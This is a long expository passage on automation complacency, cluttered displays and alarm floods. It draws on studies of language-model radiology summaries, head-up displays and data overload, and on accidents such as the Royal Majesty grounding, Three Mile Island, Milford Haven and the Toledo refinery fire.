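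Software can also leave out a problem because nobody asked about it. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung with air building up around it. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two models mentioned the emergency in fewer than 10% of cases and the other two in about half.

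The four models are older than the best current ones, and another model in the study reported emergencies reliably, so the rates don't apply to AI in general. Shin argues that such gaps could combine with complacency, because a doctor who reads a thorough account of the nodule may assume that the software would have mentioned anything worse. Shin tested no doctors, so this is a prediction, but it fits how the film readers behaved. In a smaller test with 24 cases, a separate model doing a second, open-ended check found everything that had been omitted.

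### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board estimated the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

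About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The only signs of the change were a brief chirp and the small letters "DR" on the receiver's display. The autopilot kept treating these estimates as satellite positions, and the ship drifted off course for about 33 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See give.

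To guard against bad positions, the autopilot calculated a position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed too much from the GPS receiver's position. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal that the receiver was wrong. The bridge also had a second working radio navigation system, Loran-C, but the officers regarded it as a backup in case GPS failed and did not compare the two.

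On the last evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. When a radar target appeared at about the right time, the officer took it for that buoy, but it was a different buoy that marked a wreck. Another officer later failed to see the next buoy but told the captain it had been sighted. The investigators concluded that the officers had relied too much on the automated position display. Like the crews in the engine-fire simulator, they seem to have interpreted weak evidence to match what the automation had led them to expect.

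### How often an operator should check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails, even if they divide their attention perfectly. Before calling operators complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

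The reasoning about when to check an aid's advice also applies to looking for failures it has not reported. Let *p* be the probability that the automation has failed, *L* the loss if nobody notices, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the failure and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A person who skips checks that fail this test will miss some failures and will still have made the right choice.

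Even by Moray and Inagaki's standard, however, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked too little, or at least checked the wrong thing. If comparing GPS with Loran-C took two dollars' worth of an officer's time and had a 90% chance of revealing a failure that would cost $7 million, it was worth doing unless the chance of such a failure was below about 1 in 3 million. Their hourly GPS plots were worthless as a check because *d*, the chance of revealing the failure, was zero.

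In most experiments the answer is less obvious, because nobody has said what a missed failure costs. Skitka's flights lasted 4,000 seconds in all, so the six unannounced events came about once every 667 seconds. Suppose that one look at the gauges and map takes a second from steering, and that an unnoticed problem does harm *h* every second until someone finds it, measured in seconds of steering. With a look every *T* seconds, the problem goes unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds on average, so the total cost per second is

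1/*T* + *hT*/(2 × 667)

This is lowest when *T* is the square root of 1,334/*h*. A gauge in the experiment returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing, so someone who looks less often than every ten seconds will miss some events.

| Harm from each second of delay, in seconds of steering | Best interval between looks | Ten-second events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 seconds | 73% |
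| 5 | 16 seconds | 39% |
| 20 | 8 seconds | None |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, close to the figure in the middle row. Students without it had to find all 100 events themselves, or one every 40 seconds. For them the best interval is nine seconds or less in every row, so they should have missed almost nothing, and they missed 3%. Perfectly rational monitoring could therefore explain the whole difference between the two groups.

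The calculation doesn't show that the students were rational, because the costs in the table are invented, and different costs would make the same students look careless or overcautious. It also omits the aid's wrong instructions, which gave students with the aid another reason to look. But it does show that we can't tell from Skitka's result alone whether the students were complacent or using their time sensibly.

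*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a more detailed model of this kind to data from an earlier flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, which suggests complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have had the opposite effect. In that model, the best pattern of looks was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above, rarer failures justify fewer looks. Whether the same people are judged complacent can therefore depend on how the modeller assigns penalties.

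Operators also have to estimate how likely a failure is, which is hard to judge from experience when failures are rare. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330 hours, at a 95% confidence level. That uncertainty matters little for a laboratory gauge. But on a ship, 1,000 hours without a failure are far too few to justify ending checks, because a check takes little effort and an undetected failure can cost millions.

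### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk concept, an everyday label that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that such labels replace one broad term with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts, that they are hard to prove wrong, and that people apply them to situations far removed from the original research. Dekker had made a related argument with David Woods in 2002.

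Accident reports are especially open to this criticism. An investigator's explanation that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent is circular if the only sign of complacency is that they missed it. Merritt and colleagues make the same objection to researchers who infer complacency only from errors. Layton, Smith and McCoy avoided the word "overreliant" for a similar reason when they described the pilots who accepted the route between two storms.

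Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) are scientific concepts supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can distinguish them from good or bad performance. Different states also call for different remedies. A person who misses a failure because of overload needs less work, while someone who trusts the automation too much needs a better idea of when it fails.

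This answers the charge of circularity wherever researchers measure monitoring directly, as Metzger and Parasuraman did with eye movements. It doesn't answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because knowing that a controller looked at the radar less doesn't show how much looking would have been enough. It also leaves open why complacency occurs. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* acknowledges that researchers know a good deal about the circumstances in which it occurs but have had little strong psychological theory of why, and proposes a computational model to fill that gap.

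Researchers have used the word "complacency" loosely, even when trying to measure a person's general tendency toward it. The standard questionnaire, from 1993, mostly asks how far people trust various machines, such as whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote new items about monitoring automation while busy and gave both sets to 475 people online, then asked how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations. Only the new items predicted the answers, with a correlation of 0.42 in size. This is weak evidence about what people would do at work, because their attitudes to monitoring may well predict what they say about monitoring. But it suggests that trusting machines and failing to check them are different.

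An accident investigator can avoid the circular argument by looking for a record of what the operators checked. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, and anyone who had examined the chart before the ship ran aground could have seen that every position came from the same receiver.

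## How added display content hides critical items

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* never compared their position with the one instrument that would have shown it was wrong. Operators also miss information that is on their screen or one keystroke away, and adding more information can make this more likely. Extra items on a display slow the search for the one that matters. Symbols laid over a scene, or a marker pointing to part of it, can distract a person from something more important nearby. Data that won't fit on one screen go on a separate page that operators may not open. The facts an operator needs may also be scattered across more documents than anyone can read.

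### Crowded displays

When an item looks much like its neighbours, people have to search for it by checking items roughly one at a time. At a quarter of a second each, finding one item takes about 1.4 seconds on average among 10 items and 12.6 seconds among 100. An operator with only ten seconds can check 40 items, so they will always find the right one among 10 but will miss it 60% of the time among 100. The number of items matters much less if the important one has a colour or movement that nothing else on the screen shares.

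People do not seem to allow for this when they choose a display. In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) tested how well undergraduates understood weather maps and asked whether users know which display suits a task. Irrelevant variables, such as temperature on a map used to find air pressure, make the map harder to interpret. Yet given a choice, both lay people and experienced weather forecasters tended to pick the more complicated maps, according to *For Map Users, Less May Be More*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Hegarty's review of this research.

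Smallman and St. John (2005) had offered an explanation for such preferences in *Naive Realism*. People think of seeing as effortless and accurate, so they expect to understand a detailed, realistic picture at a glance. But they have to pick out the relevant parts, and the detail gets in the way. Smallman and St. John argued that display designers share this expectation, so asking users what they want may only confirm the designers' mistake.

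The forecasters' preference may be more sensible than it looks. In a map-reading test, the experimenter chooses the question in advance, so the test can show how variables irrelevant to that question hinder the reader, but not how they might be useful. A forecaster at work often doesn't know the question yet. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, a complex map may slow a judgement about one variable but give the forecaster a deeper understanding of the weather.

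Pilots face the same trade-off. In *Operational Human Factors Considerations for Head-Worn Display (HWD) Usage in Civil Aviation*, Susindar, Ferris and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on displays that pilots wear or look through. They concluded that too much information slows the detection of both expected and unexpected changes, while too little hinders decisions.

### Pages nobody has opened

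A designer can reduce clutter by moving some data to another page. The flight-planning program put its wind data on a separate page, and several pilots who never opened it chose a slower route into a headwind.

David Woods called the general problem the keyhole effect, because seeing a plant through computer screens is like looking into a large room through a keyhole. Older control rooms had a wall of gauges, each in a fixed place, so an operator could glance across all of them or notice a needle move while doing something else. Computerised control rooms replaced the wall with a few screens, on which operators can call up hundreds of pages but see only a handful at a time.

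A change on a closed page doesn't attract the operator's attention because it isn't visible. To find it, the operator must suspect that something has changed, remember which page would show it, and open that page, usually in place of the one already on the screen. Checking every page is impractical because 200 pages at 15 seconds each take 50 minutes, and by then what the operator saw on the first pages is about 50 minutes out of date. Operators therefore choose pages based on what they already think is wrong. If they are mistaken, they open the pages related to that idea and miss the evidence against it on the pages they leave closed.

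Computers made this problem more common but did not create it. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let reactor coolant escape into a drain tank. The tank's gauges would have helped reveal the leak, but they were on the back of a panel, out of sight of the main console. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak.

Operators who understand the problem sometimes recreate the fixed layout of a wall of gauges. In *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (1996), Richard Cook and Woods described how anaesthetists in heart surgery dealt with a new monitor that combined several instruments in one computer display. The anaesthetists set up a fixed arrangement of windows and avoided switching between them during the busy parts of an operation. This kept the display stable, but they lost most of the flexibility that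 the manufacturer had added. Anything outside their chosen windows was also likely to stay out of sight when they were busiest.

Adding a variable to the main display slows every search of that display, but moving it to a hidden page means the operator has to remember that it exists. The better choice depends on how often the variable matters and whether the operator would know when to look for it. Some pilots on cross-country flights didn't open the wind display, even though they knew that wind affects fuel.

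### An aircraft on the runway

A head-up display shows the most important flight data without a separate page. A glass plate in front of the pilot reflects speed, altitude and guidance symbols so that they appear over the scene outside. A pilot landing in poor weather can follow the symbols and watch for the runway without looking down.

Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, put eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator with low visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. The pilots held their flight path better with the head-up display. But when a wide-body jet unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. At a landing speed of 140 knots, an airliner travels about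 170 metres in the extra 2.38 seconds. Two pilots using the head-up display never saw the jet.

This famous result rests on very few landings. *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1994) points out that an experimenter had drawn two pilots' attention to the jet, which left only four usable trials with the head-up display and two without. If the two pilots who missed the jet were among the four with the display, chance alone would put both misses in that group 40% of the time.

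The comparison was also unequal because pilots with conventional instruments had a reason to look outside sooner, whatever the effect of the glass plate. Late in the approach, they could steer best by looking at the runway, while the head-up display was the most accurate guide for pilots who had it. In another test from the same experiment, the instruments led pilots to one side of the runway. When the real runway came into view, seven of the eight reported that they abandoned the head-up display and steered by what they saw. Pilots could evidently shift their attention when the scene outside gave them an obvious reason.

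There are two main explanations for how a pilot could look straight at a jet and not see it. One is that attention can select one of two images in the same place. In a 1975 experiment that Long describes, people who followed one of two video games superimposed on a screen were very poor at noticing even conspicuous events in the other. The other explanation is that pilots using a head-up display may never deliberately stop to check the runway, because it is always in their line of sight. Pilots who look down at their instruments know they cannot see the runway, so they look up at regular intervals.

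Long tried to separate the effects of display position and format. Thirty-two pilots flew simulated approaches through cloud. Each used the same symbols in two positions, over the outside view (head-up) and 13 degrees below it. On the last approach, a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway. Pilots using the head-up position were slower to abandon the landing, a difference that would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

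That result has a weakness too, because Long measured when the pilots pulled up rather than when they saw the jet. Six pilots said they had seen it but waited to pull up because they thought it might take off before they landed. Long excluded these six and a seventh who had expected the jet because of an earlier experiment, so the comparison covers 25 pilots with one landing each.

In the same experiment, pilots flying in cloud kept closer to the correct path when the symbols were in the head-up position. Once the runway appeared, this advantage lasted only for conformal symbols, which match the scene, such as an outline that lies over the real runway and moves with it. These symbols seem to add less clutter because pilots see the outline and the runway as one object. After leaving the cloud, pilots controlled their airspeed worse with the head-up position, probably because the speed appeared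 as a plain number that matched nothing outside.

Of the 32 pilots, 27 preferred the head-up position, including all 16 who had the matching runway outline. Their preference was reasonable, since the head-up position helped them stay on the correct path approach after approach. The slower response to an obstacle could appear only on the last of the 36 approaches, and a pilot who responded a few seconds late would have had little way of knowing.

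### How much the displays cost

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that compared the same information presented head-up and head-down. The head-up position was better for most tasks. Pilots were worse at detecting events on final approach with head-up displays, but only when the events were entirely unexpected. The effect did not appear in pilots who thought an aircraft might enter the runway.

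*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) later pooled 26 simulation studies to estimate the size of this effect. Each study included a rare but clearly visible event, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 32% of these events. Ten of the studies tested a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through.

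| Events the pilots missed | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display, all events | 39% | 31% |
| Head-up display, events outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display, events inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| Highway in the sky, events outside the aircraft | 45% | 22% |
| Highway in the sky, first such event only | 55% | 33% |

The difference for events inside the cockpit is small enough to be due to chance. The highway in the sky had the larger effect, although in all ten studies it was on the instrument panel and covered none of the outside view. An absorbing display can evidently keep pilots from noticing events outside even when it doesn't block their view. Following its tunnel is easy and gives constant feedback, so a pilot has little reason to look up.

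Expectation mattered about as much as the equipment. Pilots missed half of the first events outside the aircraft but only 23% of later ones. Since an airline pilot may go a career without finding another jet on the runway, the figure for first events is probably the better guide to real flights. However, many of the studies tested pilots flying alone, and a second pilot in an airliner might see what the first one missed.

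These percentages also pool all the events and misses from different experiments, so a large study with hard-to-see events could raise the figure for whichever display it used most. Hooey and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots behind two of the figures may have differed in experience. Such differences could explain the gap of 8 or 9 percentage points for head-up displays, but it would be hard to explain the 23-point gap for the highway in the sky this way.

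Even if the smaller gap is accurate, airlines may still be right to keep head-up displays. Suppose an obstacle appears on one approach in 100,000. A display that raises the chance of missing it by 9 percentage points would cause one extra miss in about 1.1 million approaches. The display would be worth having if better control of the flight path prevented more than one equally serious accident over the same number of approaches.

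Some additions also helped pilots notice problems. Four of the studies tested whether pilots caught mistakes in an air traffic controller's instructions. Pilots missed 69% of these mistakes when the instructions came only as text on a screen and 38% when they came as text and speech. The speech repeated the text, so it didn't give pilots more to search through. Drawing the instructed route on a map seemed to help with subtle mistakes, such as an instruction to enter an occupied taxiway. Pilots missed 75% of those with the drawing and 86% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The drawing did not help with instructions that were plainly impossible.

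### The marked target and the one beside it

Software can mark important items that operators might miss in a crowded scene, and this works well for the items it marks. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested how marking some items affects whether operators notice the others.

Eight civilians and eight military personnel searched hilly terrain shown on the walls of a small room. On each trial, they looked for a camouflaged tank, soldier or land mine. Glasses simulated a helmet display, which showed an arrow pointing toward every tank and half of the mines, but never toward a soldier. When the target came into view, the arrow became a frame that marked it. On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device was also present, always within 15 degrees of a tank or soldier and never marked. The researchers told participants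 that reporting the device was their top priority, and gave it stronger contrast with the terrain to make it easier to see.

People found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, and they found mines much faster when arrows marked them. But they reported only 53% of the nuclear devices near a marked tank, compared with 72% of those near an unmarked soldier.

Yeh and colleagues concluded that the marker drew attention to the tank and away from the device. Some of this effect could have a simpler cause, because each trial ended when the person reported one object. Someone looking for an unmarked soldier had to search a wide area and had more time to come across the device, whereas the arrow led straight to the tank, and reporting the tank ended the search. People who did report the device took less time when a marked tank was nearby, which fits this explanation because they had only a short time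 to notice the device before they would have reported the tank.

The two explanations suggest different precautions. If people stop searching too early, a rule to keep looking after finding the marked target should help them find many of the items they now miss. The rule would help less if the marker keeps people from noticing things right beside it. The experiment cannot show how much each effect contributed to the misses, and the same uncertainty applies to the film readers who missed unmarked cancers on mammograms.

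Participants also knew the device could appear and met it on one trial in ten, so the experiment tested attention to something uncommon but not unexpected. Hooey and colleagues' figures suggest that people would miss an unexpected object more often. However, a soldier whose life depended on finding the device might search more carefully than a volunteer in a simulator.

Later experiments tested less reliable markers. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel search for camouflaged targets using markers of varying reliability. According to Yeh's (2000) dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, markers again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, and the size of this effect depended on the markers' reliability. The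 effect therefore depends partly on what people believe about the marker, as well as on its brightness or position.

One advantage of placing markers over the scene is that it can help people find the target sooner when a marker is wrong. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet display with a handheld one. Susindar and colleagues report that when the marker pointed more than 90 degrees away from the target, people took an average of 56.8 seconds to find the target with the helmet display and 101.4 seconds with the handheld one. The helmet display let them see the marker and the terrain together, which may have made it easier to notice the mismatch. A person with a handheld display has to look back and forth and remember one while looking at the other.

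### Two thousand documents

Pilots and soldiers in these experiments searched one scene, but intelligence analysts have to find relevant facts in more reports than they could read, and those facts may make sense only in combination. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, call this data overload. It occurs when people find it extremely hard to pick out a small significant part of a vast body of data and assemble it into a coherent account.

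The researchers watched ten professional analysts investigate the failure of Ariane 501, a European rocket that broke up shortly after launch in June 1996. The analysts had a database of about 2,000 documents. Working under time pressure and outside their specialities, they had to explain why the launch failed and what its consequences would be. They searched by keyword, narrowed the results, read a small sample and then gave a spoken briefing.

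A keyword search can make some critical documents easier to find while hiding others. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 documents are critical and an analyst has time to read 20. Random reading gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one critical document. If a keyword search returns 100 documents, five of them critical, reading 20 of the results raises that chance to 68%. But the search leaves out the other five critical documents, and the analyst could read all 100 results without learning that they exist.

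The importance of the missing documents depends on why the search left them out. An analyst who thinks the engine failed will search for engines, and may miss a report blaming the software because it uses none of the same words. The analyst reads many documents about engines and may grow more confident with each. As with the few pages open in a control room, the analyst's first idea about the problem determines which evidence they see.

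Some analysts missed critical information and made inaccurate statements in their briefings. Patterson and colleagues traced the inaccurate statements to three sources: default assumptions, information that had been wrong from the start, and information that had once seemed accurate. Analysts can easily repeat outdated information when they work from a large archive. A projected date for the next launch may be reasonable when a newspaper prints it and obsolete a month later, but the old article stays in the database and matches the same keywords. An analyst who reads only that article has no sign that the date has changed.

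Analysts who made no inaccurate statements spent longer on the task, read more documents and relied on better ones. A longer search may protect people from error, or careful analysts may both read more and check their statements. With only ten people, it is hard to separate the two explanations. In either case, there was too much material to read in full, so the analysts had to sample it, and those who read the least were the most likely to make errors.

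### Commanders with more information

Two lines of research on command decisions suggest that giving people more information often doesn't help them, even when it is relevant. Omodei and colleagues, in *More Is Better?* (2005), studied people directing crews against simulated fires and found that those with more information did no better. The researchers attributed this to commanders' belief that more is always better, which leads them to use all the information and resources they have, even when doing so overloads them.

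Marusich and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*, varied how much task-relevant information people received in a simulated military command task. More information did not improve performance in either of their two experiments. In the second, people worked in pairs, and those who received more information rated their own understanding of the situation lower and trusted their partners less. Incorrect information about a source's reliability also led to worse decisions.

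These experiments count against the assumption that relevant, accurate information must help whoever receives it. Each extra report takes time to read and compare with the others, and a commander may spend that time on a report that would not change the decision. The experiments did not show that extra information is useless, because a person who already has enough to decide well cannot gain much from more, and an experiment can fail to detect a small improvement.

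For the pilots on the flight to Joliet, by contrast, a single fact about the wind would have changed which route looked better. An added item is valuable when it could change the choice and the operator can quickly recognise this, but a designer can't easily predict this for every situation.

### What counts as critical

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) argued that data overload persists mainly because the importance of a piece of data depends on the other data, on what the operator is trying to do and on what the operator expects. They thought that two common descriptions of overload miss this. Some people describe it as clutter and propose showing less, while others describe it as too much work for the time available and propose having software do some of it.

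On the San Antonio flight, for example, the distance between two storms in eastern Texas doesn't matter to a pilot who is flying west of both, but it becomes the most important fact on the map once the pilot considers flying between them. If software removed minor details before the pilot had chosen a route, it would have no basis for keeping or removing that distance. The same instrument reading can also mean different things in different situations. A half-full tank is normal in a plant that is running steadily, but alarming if an operator has spent the last ten minutes filling it.

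No fixed filter can therefore be right in every context. But a filter that removes the right things 99 times in 100 may save enough time to be worth the occasional loss, particularly if the operator can easily see what it removed. Woods and colleagues' argument is strongest against filters that remove data without leaving a trace, because the operator then cannot notice when the context has changed.

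Woods and colleagues based their alternative on the idea that "organisation precedes selectivity". People first see a scene as a set of objects and groups, which lets them turn to whatever matters without examining everything else. The researchers wanted displays to arrange data similarly, around the relationships, events and contrasts that are informative in a particular kind of work. A flight-planning display might draw each route as a band whose width showed its distance from the nearest storm. A pilot could then have seen the eastern route to San Antonio narrow sharply at the gap without reading any more numbers.

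That display would work only because its designer already knew that distance from storms mattered. Arranging data around some relationships makes others harder to see, so the designer still decides in advance what operators will need. But a bad arrangement does less damage than a bad filter, because the data stay on the screen and an operator with a different question can still find them.

Language models can filter information by context, which older software could not do, because an operator can tell them the task. Their summaries still depend on the operator asking a broad enough question. In Shin's tests, the models often left out an emergency when the request concerned only a nodule. A doctor who reads such a summary instead of the full case doesn't have to search a crowded page, but nothing on the screen shows that the case included an emergency.

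## Alarm floods and false alarms in control rooms

Control rooms have alarms so that operators don't have to search hundreds of readings for the few that need attention. Alarms stop helping during an alarm flood, when an emergency sets off too many at once. They also fail when so many prove false over months of ordinary work that operators gradually stop responding.

### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

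Engineers usually give each sensor its own limits. If the level in a tank rises above 90%, for example, the control system sounds an alarm and adds a line to a list on the operator's screen. Each alarm depends only on one reading and one limit, regardless of conditions in the rest of the plant.

The equipment in a plant is connected, so a fault in one place disturbs readings in many others. If a cooling pump fails, the flow and pressure beyond it fall, and the vessel it was cooling heats up. Pressure in the vessel then rises, which may trip a second pump. Many of these readings have both a "high" and a "high-high" alarm, so one failed pump can easily cause a dozen alarms. If the unit then shuts down, dozens more may sound, because the alarms are set for a running plant and would treat the normal low flow of a stopped one as a problem.

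Nearly all of these alarms are accurate, but the alarm for the pump sounds just like the alarms for its consequences. The order of the alarms is also unreliable, because the alarm for a consequence may sound before the alarm for its cause. A pressure can pass its limit within seconds, while a slowly filling tank takes ten minutes. Sometimes the cause has no alarm, as when a valve sticks and no sensor measures its position.

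The same alarm can also sound repeatedly. If the limit is 90% and ripples move the reading between 89.5% and 90.5%, the alarm may sound every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this with a deadband, which requires the reading to move back past the limit by a set margin before the alarm can sound again.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident and that operators had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A printer recorded the alarms, but it fell more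 than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing part of the record.

The panel had also been of little use on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. To identify new alarms on such a panel, an operator has to remember which ones were already lit.

An indicator light led the operators to think the relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had been trained to keep the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, from filling completely, and they feared it was about to. Much of the reactor core then stood above the water for long periods and suffered severe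 damage.

It is hard to say how much the alarms contributed. In September 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the level in the pressuriser was rising. That mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the leak was blocked after about 20 minutes. Since two crews misread the level in the same way, their training probably explains the mistake better than the alarms do. The alarms may have done more to prolong the leak, because the operators had to pick out the other signs that the valve was open while a hundred alarms were going off.

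Other investigations blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The engineering firm Burns and Roe recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing the plant but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator complained to superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

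### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and eventually got into a pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

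HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is barely enough time to read an alarm and far too little to work out its cause.

Control systems usually give each alarm a priority so that operators can turn to the serious ones first, but 87% of the alarms at Milford Haven were high priority. A table published by the equipment maker Emerson gives typical targets of about 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low. If the 275 alarms had the same mix as the whole system, an operator who ignored everything below high priority would still have had 239 left, compared with about 14 under the typical targets.

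Better alarm priorities would have been of limited help in both accidents, because each began with a valve whose position the control room showed wrongly. The system had no alarm for that valve, so no ranking could have put one at the top of the list. Better priorities could only have drawn attention to consequences, such as a rising level, that might have led an operator back to the valve.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

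The most widely used limits on alarm rates come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a group of companies that own and run industrial plants. Its 1999 edition recommended an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It described 20 to 100 alarms in those ten minutes as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as very likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, recommends that systems be in flood less than about 1% of the time. Engineers usually define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

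Some evidence supports the limit of ten. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of video recordings of operators training for plant upsets in a simulator. Operators took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. Research on workload suggests that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, so each alarm needs about 61 seconds (49 divided by 0.8), which allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. The 49 seconds is an average, and a few difficult alarms could occupy an operator for longer.

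Reising and Montgomery then compared the EEMUA limits with monthly records from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and chemical plants. About a third met the limit for normal running. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 of the 37 had at least one with more than 100. The two best consoles never exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes, but they may have had no serious upset. The companies supplied more data from their better consoles, so typical plants of the time were probably worse. The records are more than 20 years old, but a recent accident shows that the problem persists.

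On 20 September 2022, liquid naphtha overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The resulting fire killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, at a console that one operator normally staffed. Dealing with those alarms at 49 seconds each would have taken about 50 hours.

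| | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA limit, normal running | Less than 1 |
| Average for the 37 consoles | 2.3 |
| EEMUA limit, after a major upset | 10 |
| Toledo, average over 12 hours | 52 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |
| Toledo, worst ten minutes | 281 |

According to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was a high-priority alarm with its own colour, but nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 6:17, after 55 alarms had come in. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes indicated a high flow into the drum from another unit, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. It once sounded 22 times in a minute, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it.

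The CSB concluded that the refinery could have made the flood more manageable by using deadbands and short delays to stop alarms from repeating. Those changes probably would not have been enough. During those 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times. Even if each had sounded only once, the operators would have had about 27 every ten minutes, still well over the limit.

The refinery had met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022. In January its operators had fewer than five alarms an hour and were in flood 0.18% of the time. But the target for time in flood is 1%, which is 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, so a plant can meet it even if one operator spends most of a shift in flood. The company that now runs the refinery has since told the CSB that it tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

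### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

Real disturbances cause most alarms during an alarm flood, but in normal operation, operators often get alarms when there is no fault. Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough.

Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 periods. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one. In 100,000 periods there will be 100 faults, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 periods. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

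99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%

Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that signal real faults to only 9.1%. The false alarms come from the 99,900 periods without a fault, so the share depends almost entirely on how often the detector sounds an alarm during those periods. The same arithmetic applied to the Patriot batteries' missile reports.

Moving the limit further from normal readings reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more faults. The table shows this trade-off for the same 100,000 periods, assuming readings follow a bell curve with the same spread whether or not there is a fault.

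| Limit | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Further from normal | 94 | 6 | 100 | About half |
| Further still | 82 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

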